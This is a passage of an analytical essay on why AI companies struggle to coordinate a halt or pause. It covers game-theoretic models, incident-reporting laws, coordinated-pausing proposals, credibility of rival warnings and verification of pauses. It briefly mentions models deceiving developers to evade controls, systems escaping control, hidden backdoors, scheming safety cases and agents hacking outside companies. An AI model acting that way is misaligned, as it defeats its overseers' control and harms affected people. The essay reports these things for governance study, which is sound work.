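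The tests have to be frequent enough, though. In the earlier case, where danger rises by 0.1 a month from 0, a monthly test with a cutoff of 0.39 gives its first fail in month four, and everyone halts. A test every three months gives its first fail in month six, when 98 percent of operators would have halted on their own evidence anyway.

In Deepal Basak and Zhen Zhou's *Diffusing Coordination Risk* (2020), a borrower spreads out its creditors' decisions as well as its disclosures. The creditors decide in small groups on different dates, and after each date everyone learns whether the borrower is still solvent. Each group knows that the borrower has survived earlier withdrawals, and that its own withdrawals are too few to bring the borrower down unless the borrower was already close to failing. If these announcements are frequent enough, no creditor withdraws, whatever its private signal.

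A direct copy would be harmful for AI. If operators gain from halting only when the race ends, regular news that the race is still on would likewise discourage them from halting. Announcing each halt would be more useful. Suppose five operators decide one after another, a day apart, and all know that θ is 0.4. The last will halt if at least three others have, since the penalty is then at most 0.25. The fourth can foresee this, the third can foresee the fourth's choice, and so on back to the first, which halts because it expects all the others to follow. It bears the full penalty for a day instead of months. This works only if the order is binding and each operator trusts the others to reason the same way.

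*Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou) studies a regulator that promises to raise an alert early if the regime is heading for failure. People who trust the promise can wait for the alert instead of acting on their own fears, so silence reassures them. Such a promise would help an AI regulator prevent panics, but it would also make a missed warning more harmful, because operators would have been relying on the silence.

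### Where incident reports go now

A regulator can apply such rules only if it knows about the danger. Three legal regimes for reporting incidents matter most to the largest AI companies.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice finalized in July 2025 explains how. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) treats the European rules as the main exception to a general lack of formal regulation in this area.

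| Rule | First report due | Do rivals receive it? | Does the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | An anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | Yearly reports from a new state office |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | No routine publication |

Under all three, the report goes only to a public authority, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. In the model, such a report changes nothing for the other operators, who still have the same signals and the same doubts about one another. A yearly summary does reach them all, but too late for a decision that has to be made within weeks, and without names it may not tell them which systems are dangerous.

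These laws could still supply the evidence for a pass/fail test. If five operators each have an independent signal with an error of 0.2, an authority that receives all five can estimate the danger with an error of about 0.09. However, none of the three regimes links the reports to an announcement that the whole industry should halt.

The definitions also limit what the authorities learn. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. An alarming evaluation result may not count as an incident, even though it may be the earliest warning a company gets. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments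 of the risk from internal use.

### The 2023 plan for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a rule that joins a warning to a shared response. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
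3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety standard, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

The plan mainly covers development, but restricting access to models in use comes close to switching them off. The third step supplies the instruction missing from the pass/fail example, so every participant knows beforehand what a fail means and what everyone else is supposed to do.

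Alaga and Schuett list three ways a developer can inform rivals of a failure: tell them directly, announce it publicly, or tell a third party that informs the rest. Separate emails, like the private letters from the testing laboratory, would leave each company unsure who else had heard. A public announcement or a single notice from a common auditor would avoid this.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the pause, which differ mainly in who enforces it. In the first, companies publish their test results and face public pressure to pause. In the second, companies sign a contract with penalties. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which tests their models and tells everyone when to pause and when to resume. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty under a regulator. Alaga and Schuett consider the first version the most feasible and the least desirable, and find the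 common auditor particularly promising. They do not resolve several legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

In the payoff model, a contractual fine for running a system after a fail lowers the halting threshold, although a company could still pay the fine and carry on, as Alaga and Schuett point out. A fine of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. If the fail also proves that θ is above 0.3, a fine of more than 0.7 makes halting the better choice even for an operator that expects no others to halt.

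The weakest part of the plan is the trigger. Alaga and Schuett say that the threshold for failing a model should be very high, yet low enough to catch every truly dangerous model, and they do not say where to set it. False alarms also become more common if any one failure stops everybody. If each of five independent tests has a 5 percent chance of failing a harmless model, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one does. Alaga and Schuett add that with several auditors, a company that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

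Since 2023, the industry has adopted parts of the first step and very little of the third. Developers routinely test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause alone with conditional promises. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access and report incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and offered evaluators access too, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). If the same evaluators worked at both companies, they would be close to the common auditor of the third version. However, neither company appears to have authorized anyone to tell its rivals to pause, or promised to obey such a notice.

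Later that month, *AISN #83* reports, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Measures like these could improve each company's own evidence, but they do not specify how the others should respond to it.

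### An early-warning system in two layers

Mehta's proposal, presented in July 2026, borrows from the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It starts from the observation that finding a risk is different from acting on it, and that checking models one by one can miss a danger building up at several companies at once. It covers the AI systems that companies use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated.

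In the first layer, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators send a government coordinator structured reports of dangerous abilities, signs that a system is escaping control, security breaches and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and passes them to expert groups for each type of threat. These groups have agreed beforehand on immediate measures, such as cutting a system off from the network.

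The coordinator also looks for patterns that no single company can see. If the same trick defeats the safeguards of two companies' models within a set period, or several companies cross a danger threshold at about the same time, the coordinator treats this as a sign of shared risk. In the global game, an operator has to guess whether its rivals are as worried as it is, but the coordinator would know.

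The second layer ties safeguards to three measurements of each system. One estimates how much damage the system could do, by multiplying its training compute by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach. Another counts the hours experts have spent trying to make it misbehave, with less weight for testers who lack independence or access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, a thousand hours of independent testing through an ordinary public interface count as 200. The last measures how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure. A system with a high potential for damage or unstable behavior needs stronger controls, such as more audits, fewer tools or a slower rollout.

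Requirements would also tighten for the whole industry when capabilities surge, much as banks have to hold more capital in a credit boom. This part bears most directly on coordination, because if every company has to slow down at once, each loses less to its rivals and has less doubt about what they will do. The rule could also respond to moderate danger by slowing companies without stopping them completely, when a full halt would be excessive.

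Mehta concedes that companies would have reasons to manipulate the measurements, and that they might race to cross a milestone before stricter rules apply. A government could also misuse the reports to spy on companies or coerce them. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the two American agencies Mehta has in mind can currently require incident reports or enforce anything. The expert groups would hear about a warning before other operators. The proposal also does not guarantee that every operator would hear the same thing at the same time, so a coordinator that wanted a general halt would still need a public signal.

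### Sharing the pace without agreeing on a limit

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who decides. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The leading companies have since disclosed much more about how fast they are moving, but have not settled any of those three points.

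*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The statement made the signatories' concern public but committed no company to anything.

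Anthropic followed in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In November, the independent evaluator METR released its own study of the company. According to AP (2026), the study found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

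METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Any disclosure rule faces this conflict, because evidence of how fast a company is approaching danger can also show its rivals how to get there. A pass/fail grade avoids much of the problem because it doesn't reveal methods.

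OpenAI went further in one respect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of pretraining loss for 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

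Pachocki also proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes this proposal and predicts new and possibly transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but leaves the first limit for the industry to set. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a developer would pass through that range in under seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. Any limit in that range would need frequent reporting to be useful.

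Loss is an awkward basis for a limit because companies differ in how they split text into tokens, the fragments that models read. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. A limit based on loss alone would also miss progress from later training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart and most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training.

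On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the exchange and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Even a perfect shared measure would not solve the coordination problem. Suppose all the operators can read θ from published curves, and it rises by 0.1 a month from 0 to 1. They could stop together in the second month, in the eighth, or only once each would be better off halting even if no one else did, and the curves give them no reason to choose one of these dates over the others. An agreed limit on θ would serve the same purpose as the instruction in the pass/fail test, because it would set one date for everyone.

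The companies may also want different limits. A limit set in loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, and one that ignored later training would favor whichever company relied most on that training. Each company might prefer either limit to none but still hold out for the one that restricted it less.

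## Can a rival's warning, or its claim to have stopped, be believed?

Companies that want different limits also have reasons to mislead one another about the danger. Unlike a public testing body, which gains nothing when a company halts, a competitor may gain a great deal by taking on the halted company's customers.

Suppose two operators face a danger level θ of 6 and a competitive penalty c of 10. Each gains 6 if both halt and 3 if it keeps running while its rival halts, so a joint halt is still an equilibrium. But each operator now wants its rival to halt even if it plans to keep running. It would therefore claim, truthfully or not, that the danger is grave and that it is about to switch off its own system, so the rival learns nothing from the claim.

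### Warnings that look like tactics

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two competing labs that each have a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab suspects that its rival has inflated the risk, the rival's evidence will not persuade it to act, even when the danger is imminent.

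The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its existing state after conditions change. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set the level of risk at which they will act too high, and even compelling warnings then don't lead them to act together.

Such a threshold could last in the payoff model. Suppose c = 10, each lab is known to act only when θ is above 9, and both accept evidence that θ is exactly 8. Each would gain 8 if both acted, but a lab that acted alone would lose 2, and neither has reason to think the other has lowered its threshold. Small private errors in measuring θ would lower the threshold to 5, but evidence that both labs accept as exact removes those errors.

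The second result is that a lab can destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe. In the earlier example of monthly safety tests, one bad result raised an operator's estimate of the danger from 10 to 21 percent. But if a rival believes that the lab ran five such tests and showed it only the worst, its estimate rises to only 12 percent. Even a harmless system, with a 30 percent chance of a bad result on each test, has an 83 percent chance of at least one bad result in five. The rival will discount an honest lab's single test just as much if the lab can't prove that it ran no others. The lab would do better to announce five tests in advance and report all the results. If four were bad, the rival's estimate would rise to 59 percent.

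The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. One plausible reason is that the sender then risks being caught exaggerating. If a lab gains 3 from an exaggeration that its rival believes and loses 12 if the rival discovers it, the lab benefits from exaggerating only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. A rival that is years behind cannot check a claim about a more advanced system, while one that can already run the same tests hardly needs the warning. Warnings between competitors should therefore help most just before the second lab would have seen the danger anyway, when they can speed up a halt only a little.

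The paper also assesses how well current early-warning systems resist this kind of gaming. It derives a simplified way to score warnings from a published safety case for scheming, a structured argument about whether an AI could be secretly working against its developers.

### News about danger, news about progress

A rival that can nearly verify a warning is usually close behind the sender in the race. The warning's evidence of danger gives such a rival a reason to stop, but the warning may also give it a reason to hurry by showing how far the sender has got.

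*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the second kind of evidence. In its model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and each chooses a level of safety effort from 0 to 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety effort. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety effort and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state may know neither state's capability, only its own, or both.

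The effect of openness depends on how close the states are in capability. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the better performer always wins and that coming second is worth a tenth as much as winning. By the paper's formulas, a state with a capability of 1 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety effort of 0.53. If both states have a capability of 1 and both know it, neither puts any effort into safety, and disaster is certain. If the rival's capability is only 0.1 and both know it, the leader can choose full safety.

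If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the overall chance of disaster in this extreme case is about 8 percent when each state knows only its own capability and 21 percent when both capabilities are public. When luck matters more, and a small lead in performance counts for less, close rivals gain less by cutting corners and openness becomes safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "decisiveness" for how much a small lead counts, and in their illustration the riskier condition switches at a value of 6.

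The paper's historical cases include both overestimates and underestimates of a rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 instead intensified competition by showing American leaders that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since they were chosen to fit it.

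A single announcement can be evidence both of a danger and of the sender's lead. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this episode and examines what happens when a warning is certainly true but also suggests that the sender is ahead.

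In Ding's model, a lab with proof of a dangerous capability decides whether to publish that proof. Publishing lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would harm the whole industry. A rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. The confirmed danger makes speeding up less attractive, but it also gives the rival more reason to fear being behind, because dangerous findings come more often from advanced projects.

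In the paper's numerical example, 70 percent of labs with such proof are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the sender is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced labs would keep quiet that most of the remaining warnings would come from labs that aren't advanced, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, 18 percent of advanced labs with proof and 28 percent of other labs with proof publish it, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

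These warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. Ding shows that warnings always reduce the risk on balance if the lab's only reward for publishing is its own protection from the accident, because the lab would keep quiet if they didn't. Outside rewards remove this guarantee. If the total return to publishing rises from 4 to 7 in the example, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings make an accident more likely.

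Adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside the public one cuts the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up, from 61 percent to 8 percent. It also reduces accident risk more than six times as much as the public channel alone. This works for a software flaw, which defenders can patch without the rival's help. It can't bring about a joint halt, because the rival has to hear the warning too.

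The same conflict appears in the payoff model if a warning changes both the rival's estimate of θ and the penalty it expects for halting alone. Suppose a warning raises the rival's estimate of θ from 4 to 5, but also shows that the sender is further ahead than the rival thought. If the expected penalty then rises from 10 to 13, the rival's halting threshold rises from 5 to 6.5. Its estimate was 1 below the threshold before the warning and is 1.5 below afterward, so the rival is further from halting.

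Complete openness about methods might remove the conflict. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds, so the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. But a lab that published everything while its rivals published nothing would only help them.

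### Would a disaster settle the argument?

Actors can see a public disaster for themselves, so they don't need to trust a rival's report of it. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow a race to AGI and could even speed it up.

In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an AGI worth V. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins V with probability π. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. When the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

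leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which option the player prefers. With V = 60, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, leading is worth −30 and following is worth −50, so each player wants to deploy first even though it expects a loss from doing so. If a warning shot convinces both players that the loss from a catastrophe would be 200, the payoffs fall to −80 for leading and −100 for following, and leading is still better by 20.

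Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which players deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example, it runs from 20 to 120 before the warning shot and from 20 to 220 after it. The race gets worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. A player that gives itself a 50 percent chance of success and its rival 45 percent values leading 25 more than following before the warning shot and 30 more after it, because a greater catastrophe makes it more important to keep the technology out of the rival's hands.

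The algebra is right, but it compares leading only with being beaten. Tan assumes that one player's decision to wait doesn't affect the likelihood of catastrophe, because the rival will deploy anyway. But if both hold back, neither loses anything, and the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. If a player expects to be first if it deploys, but thinks its rival may hold back too, then with D = 100 waiting is better once the player puts the chance of the rival's restraint above 40 percent. With D = 200, the threshold is 20 percent. A warning shot that raises D from 100 to 200 therefore halves the confidence each side needs in the other's restraint, but doesn't by itself make either side more confident.

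Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the study's players choose before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. The disagreement is therefore about whether companies or states that are already racing can still affect one another's choices, which can't be determined from the cancellation.

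The conclusion also depends on what people learn from the disaster. Tan assumes they learn how costly a catastrophe would be, but a serious failure might also show that the systems are less reliable than their builders thought. If both players' estimate of π fell from 50 to 15 percent, leading would be worth 1 less than following, and neither would want to lead.

The winner also might not take everything. Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States and China are in a race at all. In the original example, if the follower received 40 percent of the prize, following would be worth 4 more than leading, both before and after a warning shot.

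Tan's remedies change the payoffs. With the original numbers, an agreement to give the loser about 45 percent of the prize would delay deployment until it benefited the two players jointly. So would a deposit of 2D that the deployer forfeits if its system proves unsafe. Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still help. In this view, a warning shot matters if it frightens governments into adopting such measures.

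OpenAI's short training pause after its agents hacked outside companies in July 2026 is consistent with the argument. The breach exposed OpenAI to consequences that its rivals did not share, so those consequences would not have canceled out.

Governments might not respond to a disaster, though. The supplement on warning shots for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if a disaster did lead to a shutdown, it would probably be because people were already worried about superintelligence, and that preparations therefore cannot wait for the disaster. The forum post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes how a disaster could leave the world less able to respond: a severe pandemic that someone caused with AI's help could overwhelm governments while hardly slowing AI development.

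### When nobody can see who has stopped

A company that believes a warning still has to find out whether its rivals have acted on it. Outsiders can see when a company switches off a popular product, but they can't easily see when it stops training, because the same data centers keep serving customers.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good, and treats this as a delay in receiving news. A firm that stops keeps earning from its existing technology, but its profits shrink as its rival advances. The danger disappears only when both have stopped. The model therefore describes ending training rather than switching off running systems.

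Even with instant news, the firms go further than one firm would alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that the technology stops somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the later point where a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its present level. In one of their numerical examples, the rate of disaster is nearly twice as high at the later point as at the earlier one.

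Delayed news makes stopping first costly. In one example, if a unit of time is a year, disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. The table gives a firm's payoffs as multiples of its current annual profit.

| The firm | Its rival | News takes 2 years on average | News takes 6 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops now | Stops now | 10 | 10 |
| Waits for proof, then stops | Stops now | 5.5 | 8.1 |
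| Stops first | Stops on hearing of it | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Never stops | Never stops | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Stops now | Never stops | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A firm gains less by stopping first when news travels more slowly. Once the average delay passes 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing, and an equilibrium exists in which both firms race until disaster. The 15-year limit is this long only because the example is so dangerous. If disaster came after 1.8 years on average, the limit would be six years.

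When news of a stop travels fast enough, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium. They still overshoot the later of the two stopping points, since each would like the other to stop first. But the average overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay in the news, so it shrinks toward zero as the delay does. This is because a firm that holds out gains only until its rival's stop becomes known, while every further month in which both race harms them both.

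### Trust, and the temptation to wait for proof

So far, each firm has been sure that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. With a two-year delay and the payoffs in the table, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational.

If each firm thinks the other less than about 9 percent likely to be rational, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria for two rational firms. Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival to hold out would do better to stop first and let the rival learn of it. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the chance of this shrinks quickly as trust grows, and is at most about 4 percent when each thinks the other 50 percent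 likely to be rational. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, and they would be higher if the danger were milder.

Faster news of a rival's stop does not always help, because it can make a firm more willing to break an agreement to stop on a certain date. A firm that secretly keeps going until it has proof that its rival has stopped gives up 4.5 when the news takes two years to arrive, but only 1.9 when it takes six months. If the rival never stops, the firm is better off by 0.4 for having waited, with either delay. With a two-year delay, a firm will therefore keep to the agreed date only if it thinks its rival is at least 9 percent likely to be rational. With a six-month delay, that threshold rises to 18 percent.

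Faster news helps a firm that stops first without an agreed date, because a rational rival follows sooner. The trust the firm needs falls from 17 to 8 percent. Better monitoring can therefore prevent firms from stopping together before it makes stopping first worthwhile. At a trust level of about 8 percent, firms can stop together if news takes three years to arrive, but they always race if it takes one year. Stopping first becomes worthwhile once news takes less than about seven months.

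This suggests that the right kind of monitoring for AI companies depends on the kind of halt. Inspectors who confirm a stop within days would help a company that meant to set an example by stopping first, as long as its rivals were likely to follow. In a simultaneous halt, the same inspectors might encourage each company to carry on until it saw their report. A penalty for missing the date would directly discourage that delay.

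Prompt news that one lab has stopped is of no use if its rivals would not follow. In Gan's paper on prizes, restraint by one lab does not slow the race, because each of the others gains as much from speeding up as before. In the paper's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get through the period in which AI overtakes the best human researchers, whereas a common rule limiting research would stretch this to 69 months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms follow one another only because the danger has already grown large enough that a firm wants to stop once its rival has.

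### Secret progress behind a slower public pace

Companies can also slow down without stopping, and change their minds later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily in the background. In the model, danger begins only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means developing only as fast as safety improves.

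When the risk from getting ahead is low, firms cannot sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, both pacing and racing are equilibria. If the risk is high enough and firms see each other's progress immediately, steady racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

The paper then lets firms hide their best systems. Each new model stays internal for a fixed period, and it earns money, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts because each firm expects a race if it is caught cheating. A longer secret period lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before that race begins.

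Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 percent, that safety research moves half as fast as full-speed development, and that firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. If disaster strikes at a constant rate of 15 percent a year once the technology is ahead of safety, the paper's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with up to 28 months of secrecy. At 11 percent a year, the limit is about five months. Below 10 percent, pacing fails even with no secrecy, and at 25 percent or more, firms can sustain it however long the secrecy lasts. With any secrecy, racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk.

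In both papers, the firms know exactly how the danger depends on the level of technology (in the first) or on the technology's lead over safety research (in the second). Neither firm has a private warning sign, so the papers complement the global-games account without testing it. They explain how operators that agree about the danger might still fail to stop because they can't see what the others are doing. Real companies probably face this problem and differing evidence at once, and neither paper shows how the two would interact.

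### A pause that gets harder to check

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries could keep up a verified pause. Each gains from the pause but would gain more by advancing in secret, so each must pay for monitoring. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

The cost of monitoring rises as the pause continues. Both countries keep installing chips for other uses, and in the model computing power doubles every six months. A country that breaks the pause later can therefore advance faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years. Monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below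 6.9 months.

The calculation uses an illustrative scenario, not estimates of real countries, but it indicates which changes matter most. If both countries do matching, verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the beginning. A pause is harder to enforce when the countries are nearly equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the early-warning model, by contrast, having a rival close behind helps, because it makes a warning easier to believe.

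Gan applies the test to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause is almost twice as long as even the cheaper monitoring could support, so it would also need a faster way to respond to cheating, or a limit on the computing power each side could add during the pause.

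## What if the actors are few and their evidence is shared or unreliable?

The halting threshold of c/2 came from a model with countless small operators who make independent errors. In a monitored pause between two countries, each country is large enough to affect what the other does. Frontier AI has a handful of large companies, which may use similar tests, disagree about what the results mean, and run systems that can influence those results. Some of these differences from the model lower the threshold and others raise it.

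### One large laboratory

During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the financier George Soros and Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, argued in public about whether big speculators bring currencies down. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues studied the question in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004), using a global game in which one large trader and many small ones decide whether to attack a fixed exchange rate.

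In an AI version, a joint halt succeeds in ending the race once companies with at least a share R of the industry's business have halted. R is lower when the danger is greater, and each company has an accurate but imperfect private signal of it. Each company that halts loses 0.4 and, if the halt succeeds, gains 1. If all the companies are small, the halt succeeds whenever R is below 0.6. The table shows how this limit changes if one company has half of the industry's business.

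| What the laboratory does | Limit if its evidence is far better than the others' | Limit if its evidence is far worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at the same time as the others | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Halts first, in public | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Keeps running, in public | 0 | 0.30 |

A higher limit means a halt can succeed at a milder level of danger. When everyone decides at once, the laboratory raises the limit because half of the industry now moves as one block. It encourages the others more if it is well informed, because they can then expect it to halt when a halt would work. A poorly informed laboratory with less than 40 percent of the industry would leave the limit at 0.6.

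The payoff model gives a similar result if the penalty for halting is c times the share of the industry's business still running. In that case, a small operator that halts alone loses c. A laboratory with a share λ of the business loses only c(1 − λ), because its own systems stop together and can't take one another's customers.

Let p be the chance that the laboratory halts, as judged by a small operator exactly at its own threshold. With a flat prior, a laboratory exactly at its threshold expects a share 1 − p of the small operators to halt. If signals are accurate, both thresholds are close to the same danger level θ, and the two are indifferent when

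small operator: θ = c(1 − λp − (1 − λ)/2)

laboratory: θ = c(1 − λ)p

The solution is p = (1 + λ)/2, which gives a halting threshold of

θ* = c(1 − λ²)/2.

With c = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when every operator is small, about 0.46 when one laboratory has 30 percent of the business, and 0.375 when it has half. If it has all the business, the threshold is 0, which is the point where a halt becomes worthwhile.

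But a market leader may have more to lose than anyone else. If the laboratory with half the business would lose 2 by halting alone, while each small operator would lose 1, the threshold for everyone rises to 0.6. Corsetti and colleagues similarly warn that an investor with many assets in a currency would prefer no attack on it, and that this investor's presence makes an attack less likely.

The evidence from real currency crises is mixed. A 1998 International Monetary Fund study found that hedge funds tended to follow other investors rather than lead them, while a later international study group could not agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role in Asia.

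### A leader that halts in public

A large player has much more influence if the others see its move before they decide. In the model, a very well-informed trader attacks only when it knows the attack will succeed. The small traders can work this out, so they ignore their own signals and copy that trader, regardless of its size.

The same reasoning applies to the payoff model. Suppose a laboratory with nearly perfect evidence halts only if it will gain from doing so, given how the others will respond. An operator that follows it faces the same penalty and therefore gains too, even if its own tests look reassuring. The laboratory knows that everyone will follow, so it halts as soon as θ is above 0.

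If the laboratory's evidence is poor, the others learn little about the danger from its halt, but they no longer have to guess what half of the industry will do. With c = 1, their threshold for halting falls to 0.25 if the laboratory halts and rises to 0.75 if it publicly keeps running. At a danger level of 0.6, small operators that would halt in an industry without a dominant company therefore keep running if the leader does.

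A leading AI laboratory that switched off its main system would therefore remove one competitor and also give its rivals a reason to switch off theirs, provided they believed it had halted because of a danger they shared. They would have much less reason to follow if they thought the cause was a fault specific to its own system, a lawsuit or a shortage of computing power.

An AI laboratory that went first would also lose business until the others responded, whereas the large trader in the model loses nothing by moving early.

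Making a statement is easier than halting. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the leaders of three rival laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, but none of them switched anything off.

### When everyone's tests are wrong in the same way

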